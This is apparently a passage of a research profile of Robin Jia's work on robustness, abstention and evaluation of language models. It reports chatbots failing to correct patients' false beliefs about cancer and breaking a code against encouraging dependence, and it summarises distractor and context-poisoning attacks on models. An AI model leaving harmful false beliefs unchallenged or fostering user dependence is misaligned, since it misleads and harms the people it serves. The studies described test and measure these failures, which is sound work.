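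With Stephen Mussmann and Liang, Jia applied this measure to Quora Question Pairs, where a system decides whether two questions from Quora ask the same thing. The dataset's creators picked non-matching pairs that were similar. BERT, trained on this data, was right on 82.5% of test pairs of the same kind. But a system that looks for duplicates has to compare a question with every other question. The test questions form 8.5 billion pairs, of which about one in 190,000 is a match, and BERT's average precision across all these pairs was 2.4%. One of its confident errors was matching "How do I overcome seasonal affective disorder?" with "How do I solve puberty problem?"

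#### Choosing what to label

Labelling random pairs would not help, because a random sample of 232,100 training pairs contained only one match. The researchers instead used uncertainty sampling, a form of active learning, in which the model helps choose its own training data. They began with the 2,048 pairs whose pretrained BERT representations were most similar. After training the model on those labelled pairs, they added labelled pairs for which its estimated probability of a match was closest to 1/2, then trained it again. They ran ten rounds, including the first, each 50% larger than the one before.

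BERT normally reads both questions together, so finding the uncertain pairs would have meant running it on all 38 billion training pairs in every round. The researchers instead had BERT turn each question separately into a vector $e(x)$ and calculated

$$p(\text{match})=\sigma\big(w\cos(e(x_1),e(x_2))+b\big),\qquad w>0$$

Here $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the model learns $w$ and $b$. Because $w$ is positive, the pairs with the most similar vectors are the most likely matches, and a nearest-neighbour search can find them quickly. Almost all other pairs are clear non-matches, so the uncertain pairs are also among the nearest neighbours. With 100,000 questions, BERT would run 100,000 times per round instead of five billion.

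The researchers also tested the method on WikiQA, where the task is to decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question. They report average precision on all pairs.

| Model and training data | Quora | WikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT reading both texts together, original data | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Vector model, original data | 15.4% | 2.2% |
| Vector model, most similar pairs chosen once | 25.1% | 8.2% |
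| Vector model, uncertainty sampling | 32.5% | 20.1% |

The improvement on Quora, from 2.4% to 32.5%, came from both a new model and new training data. The vector model had already reached 15.4% on the old data, so 13 of the 30 points came without active learning. Choosing similar pairs once added about ten more, and letting the model choose repeatedly added seven. On WikiQA, the new model brought no gain by itself, so the improvement depended on the new data. The data also suit the model that selected them. BERT reached only 8.9% on Quora when it read both questions together and trained on the pairs from uncertainty sampling.

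Uncertainty sampling beat selecting similar pairs just once, partly because it found far more Quora matches (87,594 against 16,422). It also beat the original Quora data, even though that data contained all 124,625 known training matches, because its negatives were more useful for learning to distinguish matches from non-matches.

Nobody had labelled all the billions of pairs, so the researchers imputed most of the labels. They counted two Quora questions as a match if a chain of labelled matches connected them, and as a non-match otherwise. This made the active-learning model look worse than it was. When they checked 50 of its apparent errors on similar pairs by hand, only 32% were real errors. Correcting for this raised the model's estimated precision on development data from 55.1% to 79.3% at the threshold where it found 20% of the matches. For BERT trained on the original data, a similar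 check raised the estimate only from 8.2% to 9.5%.

A program simulated the data collection by revealing existing or imputed labels on request. Labeling would probably have been harder for human annotators, because the method mostly selects borderline pairs.

Jia likens the hardest negatives to naturally occurring adversarial examples, but admits that the analogy is loose. High precision requires only that errors be few relative to the number of positives, while robust accuracy requires the model to be right on every variant of an example. But the individual questions and sentences are real, unlike AddSent's.

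### Old failures and current models

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects to how other researchers have used Jia and Liang's results. The systems they tested predate modern pretraining, but later papers cite those systems' failures as evidence of what current models cannot do. An award-winning 2020 paper, for example, cites them for a claim about "current deep learning systems". The results dated quickly. Bowman reports that the best original system scored 39 F1 on AddSent, while XLNet-Base, a 2019 model, scored 69, which cuts the error by about half.

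Bowman suggests that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Jia's dissertation partly meets this standard. It names its models and adds newer ones, but the newest in its AddSent table is BERT, which was almost two years old by then. The newer XLNet-Base scored 77 on AddOneSent, still 12 points below people.

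The SQuAD 2.0 paper tested three systems that predate BERT, none of them a large language model in today's sense. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) nevertheless cites it, among other studies, as evidence that "modern LLMs" often answer confidently without enough evidence.

#### Distractors since 2024

Newer tests suggest that distracting text still misleads models, though simple attacks are much less effective than they were. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 fell from 91.1 to 77.0 F1 when the text included four fake paragraphs that suggested another chain of reasoning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Distraction*, report that fixed distractors have limited effect on contemporary models, so they use each model's behaviour to guide the search for distractors. This is closer to AddSent, which picks the sentence that most hurts the model's performance,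 than to AddOneSent, which picks one at random.

In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), Lee, Jo and colleagues added three kinds of distracting material to eleven existing datasets: random documents, unrelated chat histories, and texts that a language model had written to resemble the question. The harmonic mean of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with the lookalike texts. The harmonic mean gives extra weight to the lowest scores. With ordinary averages, the drop for lookalike texts is from about 80 to 57.

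The damage varied widely by task and model. On Musique, which requires combining facts from several passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3 to 37.4, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 85.0 to 64.3. On competition mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy declined as models reasoned at greater length amid distractors. The models date from 2025, so Bowman's warning already applies to these figures too.

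Irrelevant material by itself often does little harm. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open-weight models a four-step deduction surrounded by irrelevant rules. Most remained stable with 32 such rules, and several were still perfect with 128, though one reasoning model dropped to 65% with 64. In *QMFOL* (2026), a set of generated logic problems, distracting rules did more harm than added length. Models became less accurate as the number of distracting rules rose to 20, but Qwen3-32B scored 75.7% with 600 words or word fragments of filler, almost the same as its 76.7% without filler.

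How closely a distractor resembles the evidence matters more. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), decoys with a different label, such as "backup code", left accuracy at 100%, while decoys that repeated the evidence sentence with a different number brought it close to zero. If only the number differs, though, a person could not tell which sentence was right either. AddSent's fourth step is meant to remove sentences that contradict the answer in this way.

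#### Unanswerable questions since 2025

The evidence on unanswerable questions is less favourable to newer models. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which include questions with false premises, missing details and outdated information. This variety is far closer to the diversity that Jia found missing from SQuAD 2.0. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the datasets also contain answerable questions, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything.

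*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to say that a problem has no solution. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) shows that the signal that separates right answers from wrong ones does not also separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so making a model abstain whenever it is unsure of its answer is not enough.

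## What Jia worked on after the thesis

After Stanford, Jia spent a year as a visiting researcher at Facebook AI Research and then became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California. His group there is the ALLeGRo Lab, short for AI, Language, Learning, Generalization, and Robustness.

The last chapter of the thesis proposes five research directions: making models consistent, understanding the side effects of robust training, having people write examples that fool models, teaching models when to abstain, and fully solving synthetic tasks. Jia has published on the last three, but he seems to have done much less on the first two.

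Consistency means that related inputs get suitably related outputs. In Jia's example, a system that answers "1" to "How many birds?" about a picture must also answer "yes" to "Is there 1 bird?" This goes beyond the thesis's work on synonyms and typos, where the right answer never changes. The closest match among the later papers Jia lists is probably *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2022), since renaming a person in a passage may also change the right answer.

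Jia worries that training a model to ignore one kind of change may push it towards other unreliable clues, as happened with the film names. He cites Yin and colleagues, who found that image models that had learned to ignore pixel-level changes became more sensitive to coarser patterns and less robust when those patterns changed. His publication list includes no later paper on certified training.

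### Knowing when to abstain

Jia began working on abstention shortly before he submitted the thesis. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) starts from the view that no model can answer every unfamiliar question correctly, so a model should at least abstain when it would be wrong.

In selective prediction, a system produces an answer and a confidence score $c$, and shows the answer only if $c$ reaches a threshold $\gamma$. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 20%. Lowering the threshold raises coverage but usually raises risk too.

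The simplest confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer. Kamath and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD and tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and another dataset. When BERT gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% on the other questions, so no single threshold suits both kinds of question.

They therefore trained a calibrator, a small second model that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. It uses only the lengths of the passage and the answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities. Its training data came from SQuAD and a third dataset, so it had no examples of the unfamiliar questions in the test. The results below are averages over 20 combinations of datasets.

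| Source of the confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| BERT's own probability, after BERT also trained on the third dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of BERT's errors | 74.9% | 66.6% |

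BERT answers only about 60% of the mixed questions correctly, so even a perfect calibrator couldn't let it answer them all at 80% accuracy. Out of 100 questions, it could answer about 75, with 60 right and 15 wrong. The best calibrator in the table closes about 30% of the coverage gap between BERT's own probability and a perfect calibrator at 80% accuracy, and 18% at 90%. The calibrator is useful mainly when developers can't foresee what users will ask. If they have examples of the new questions, training BERT on them directly works better.

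Selective prediction, in which a model abstains on questions it would get wrong, differs from recognising questions that nobody could answer from the passage. Kamath and colleagues showed that progress on one task hardly helps with the other. Training BERT on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, left selective prediction almost unchanged. When they treated low calibrator confidence as a sign that a SQuAD 2.0 question was unanswerable, they got 54.0% of responses right, compared with 48.9% for always abstaining. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* later drew a similar distinction for newer language models.

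### Having people write the hard examples

At Facebook AI Research, Jia worked with Douwe Kiela and others on Dynabench, an online platform that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues introduced in *Dynabench* (2021). A person tries to write an example that the model gets wrong and sees the model's prediction at once. Other people check that the example is valid. Developers can then train a better model on the collected examples and start another round.

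Jia was one of 19 authors, so the paper is weak evidence of his own views, but its main argument is close to the thesis's. Kiela and colleagues consider the average case much less interesting than the worst case, which systems in critical settings have to handle. Developers could train a model for AddSent's fixed procedure, but they can't do the same for human writers, who can change tactics when the model improves.

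On the first four tasks, the share of examples that fooled the model ranged from 33% for natural language inference to 44% for hate speech. The writers were trying to cause errors, so these figures don't show how often the models fail on ordinary text. Kiela and colleagues also concede that such examples may be unnatural, that writers may concentrate on one model's weaknesses, and that each example costs more, about $1 compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for older datasets. They recommend mixing in ordinary examples and keeping the tests from earlier rounds.

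It was less clear whether the examples make good training data. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, including Jia, 2021) tested this over 20 rounds of data collection. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph, and the researchers used only ten paragraphs to limit the cost. Three groups of workers each wrote 11,000 statements. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The test set consisted of 979 statements that experts had written without trying to fool a model.

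Ordinary data worked best for the first four rounds, but then its benefits levelled off. After 20 rounds, training on statements written to fool the changing model led to 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary ones. Those statements were more varied and harder to classify without the paragraph. A classifier that saw only the statement guessed correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary data. Even so, the best model scored only 84.4%, while people scored 93.2%.

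The benefit also didn't extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two outside test sets, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they had started from, which hadn't been trained on any of the new statements. The result supports Wallace and colleagues' hope that many rounds would cover most of what the task requires, but only for familiar paragraphs.

### Rare wording and efficient learning

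One way to make a test harder with less work is to divide existing data differently. *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (Godbole and Jia, 2022) starts from the thesis's argument about in-distribution scores. Godbole and Jia used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how likely the wording of each example was. They put the least likely examples in the test set and the rest in the training set.

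On Spider, where a model turns a question into a database query, this reduced the accuracy of a model called T5-base from 78.6% to 66.0%, a 59% increase in errors. Errors rose by 93% on SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, and by 33% on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. The training and test examples come from the same dataset, so differences in how the data was collected can't explain the drop, as they might when a model trained on SQuAD is tested on TriviaQA.

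Part of the drop in accuracy is due to length, since longer sentences are less likely. When Godbole and Jia picked the least likely examples within each length group, accuracy on Spider was 71.3%, so about two fifths of the drop disappeared. On SNLI, however, controlling for length made the test slightly harder.

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), again with Jia, used 14 datasets to test whether models that learn from fewer examples cope better with new data. Such models might do so because they have had less chance to pick up the quirks of their training set. The researchers compared models at equal in-distribution accuracy. A model counted as more sample-efficient if it needed fewer training examples to reach that accuracy, and as more robust if it did better on other datasets.

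They tried three changes that make models more sample-efficient. The table shows what happened to average robustness.

| Change | Sentiment | Natural language inference | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Improved | Little change | Little change |
| More pretraining text | Improved | Improved | Little change |
| Phrasing the task as a prompt during training | Improved with little training data | Improved with little training data | Not tested |

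Some datasets also showed the opposite of the average result. Larger models trained on single sentences from film reviews were less robust on full-length IMDB reviews, because they had improved on sentences but not on long texts. Liu and colleagues conclude that general improvements in efficiency are unlikely to make models robust everywhere. Most of their evidence comes from BERT and RoBERTa models, which are very small by current standards.

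### Solving a synthetic task

In his thesis, Jia proposes synthetic language tasks because researchers can generate unlimited examples with correct labels, whereas wrong labels in natural data may limit how well any model can do. He admits that methods that solve an artificial task may not work on natural language, but he thinks learning to solve such a task completely would still be a useful step.

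Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, including Jia, studied a task of this sort, though not a linguistic one. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and the model has to decide which pairs of points a chain of lines connects. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 wherever two points share a line, and also wherever a point meets itself. Then

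$$(A^k)_{i,j}>0$$

exactly when a route of at most $k$ lines connects points $i$ and $j$. In the simplified Transformer that the researchers analysed, each layer can multiply together three copies of its input. The longest route it can trace is therefore 3 lines after one layer, 9 after two and $3^L$ after $L$.

The researchers trained a standard two-layer Transformer on random graphs with 20 points. It was almost perfect on new random graphs, but almost always failed on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points. The longest route in such a chain has nine lines, which two layers can in theory trace. The proofs for the simplified model explain why it failed. When many training graphs contain routes too long for the model to trace, training rewards the shortcut of guessing that two points are connected if both have many lines. When the researchers removed the graphs with overly long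 routes from the training data, both kinds of Transformer learned the exact method.

The model had scored almost perfectly in-distribution while using a wrong method, which is the danger Jia warns about in the thesis. The remedy also resembles Jia's active learning results, because the researchers chose the better training set carefully, without trying to match the test data.

### Patients, companions and memorised tests

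More recently, Jia has tested chatbots. For *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), his group worked with cancer doctors on questions based on a false belief. In one example, someone asks what to expect now that their mother, who has advanced lymphoma, will get no treatment, although some advanced lymphomas are curable. A chatbot describes end-of-life care without correcting the mistake.

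The researchers collected 994 myths about cancer and had language models write questions from imagined patients based on them. They kept questions that a model had answered without correcting the myth, and doctors then approved 585 of these. Gemini-1.5-Pro did best of seven models but fully corrected only 27.2% of the false beliefs, and GPT-4o corrected 5.8%. GPT-4-Turbo corrected 15.4%, although doctors had rated its answers to 25 real patients' questions above those of the other models and of social workers.

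These percentages don't show how often patients get bad advice, because the researchers selected questions that caused failures. Every question also contains a false belief, so the test doesn't penalise a model for objecting to sound questions. The models are now several generations old.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues, including Jia, took more care to use realistic messages in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026). This addresses Jia's earlier complaint that real users might never ask the questions in SQuAD 2.0. They wrote a code of conduct under which chatbots should be open about not being human, avoid replacing human relationships and not prolong conversations needlessly. They then assembled 969 opening messages. Of these, 322 came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and language models produced the rest by rewriting real messages.

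Grok-4.7 broke the code in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%, although the last two score higher than Grok-4.7 on a general index of capability. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference. Messages that had caused problems for older models were again overrepresented, so the rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their code reflects values not everyone shares and that a violation does not prove harm.

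Another project returns to what a high score means, since a model may do well from memory if test questions have leaked into its training data. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that developers deliberately add some test examples to the training data at known rates. Developers can then use these examples to estimate how memorisation affects the score and correct for it. In simulations, the better corrections brought the score closer to what it would have been without contamination.

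Jia has also worked on watermarks for training data, which help copyright holders find out whether a company trained a model on their texts. One version inserts fictitious knowledge into the texts. If a model can later state the invented facts, it was probably trained on those texts. This is a new subject for him, since it concerns where a model's knowledge came from rather than how well the model handles changed inputs.

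### What Jia says about his research and AI safety

Jia writes that he has "long advocated" testing the robustness and uncertainty of language systems. He cites the 2017 work on distracting sentences and the 2020 work on abstention, and places the studies of rare wording and cancer questions in the same line of research. He doesn't explicitly connect the graph task or the correction of leaked test scores to the thesis, so those links are inferences from their themes.

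His website now lists four research questions, only one of which is about testing. The others are how language models work internally, how technical research can inform law and policy, and how to combine language models with other tools for complex reasoning. When recruiting doctoral students for 2026, he was especially interested in policy concerns such as copyright and sycophancy, interdisciplinary applications, and the internal workings of models.

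He has kept the same argument for why this research matters. He ends the thesis by calling the search for weaknesses a scientific and societal necessity, because people need to understand a system's flaws to decide responsibly how to use it. In the abstract of a Chicago talk, *Auditing, Understanding, and Evaluating Large Language Models* (2025), he writes that the wide use of language models makes researchers responsible for studying them rigorously.

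Jia made his clearest statement on AI safety jointly with Huang and other colleagues. They call harms from social interaction "a core alignment problem", meaning that a chatbot can be accurate and helpful and still encourage dependence or isolation. Jia takes no position on catastrophic risks from AI in his research statement or in the abstract of the Chicago talk.
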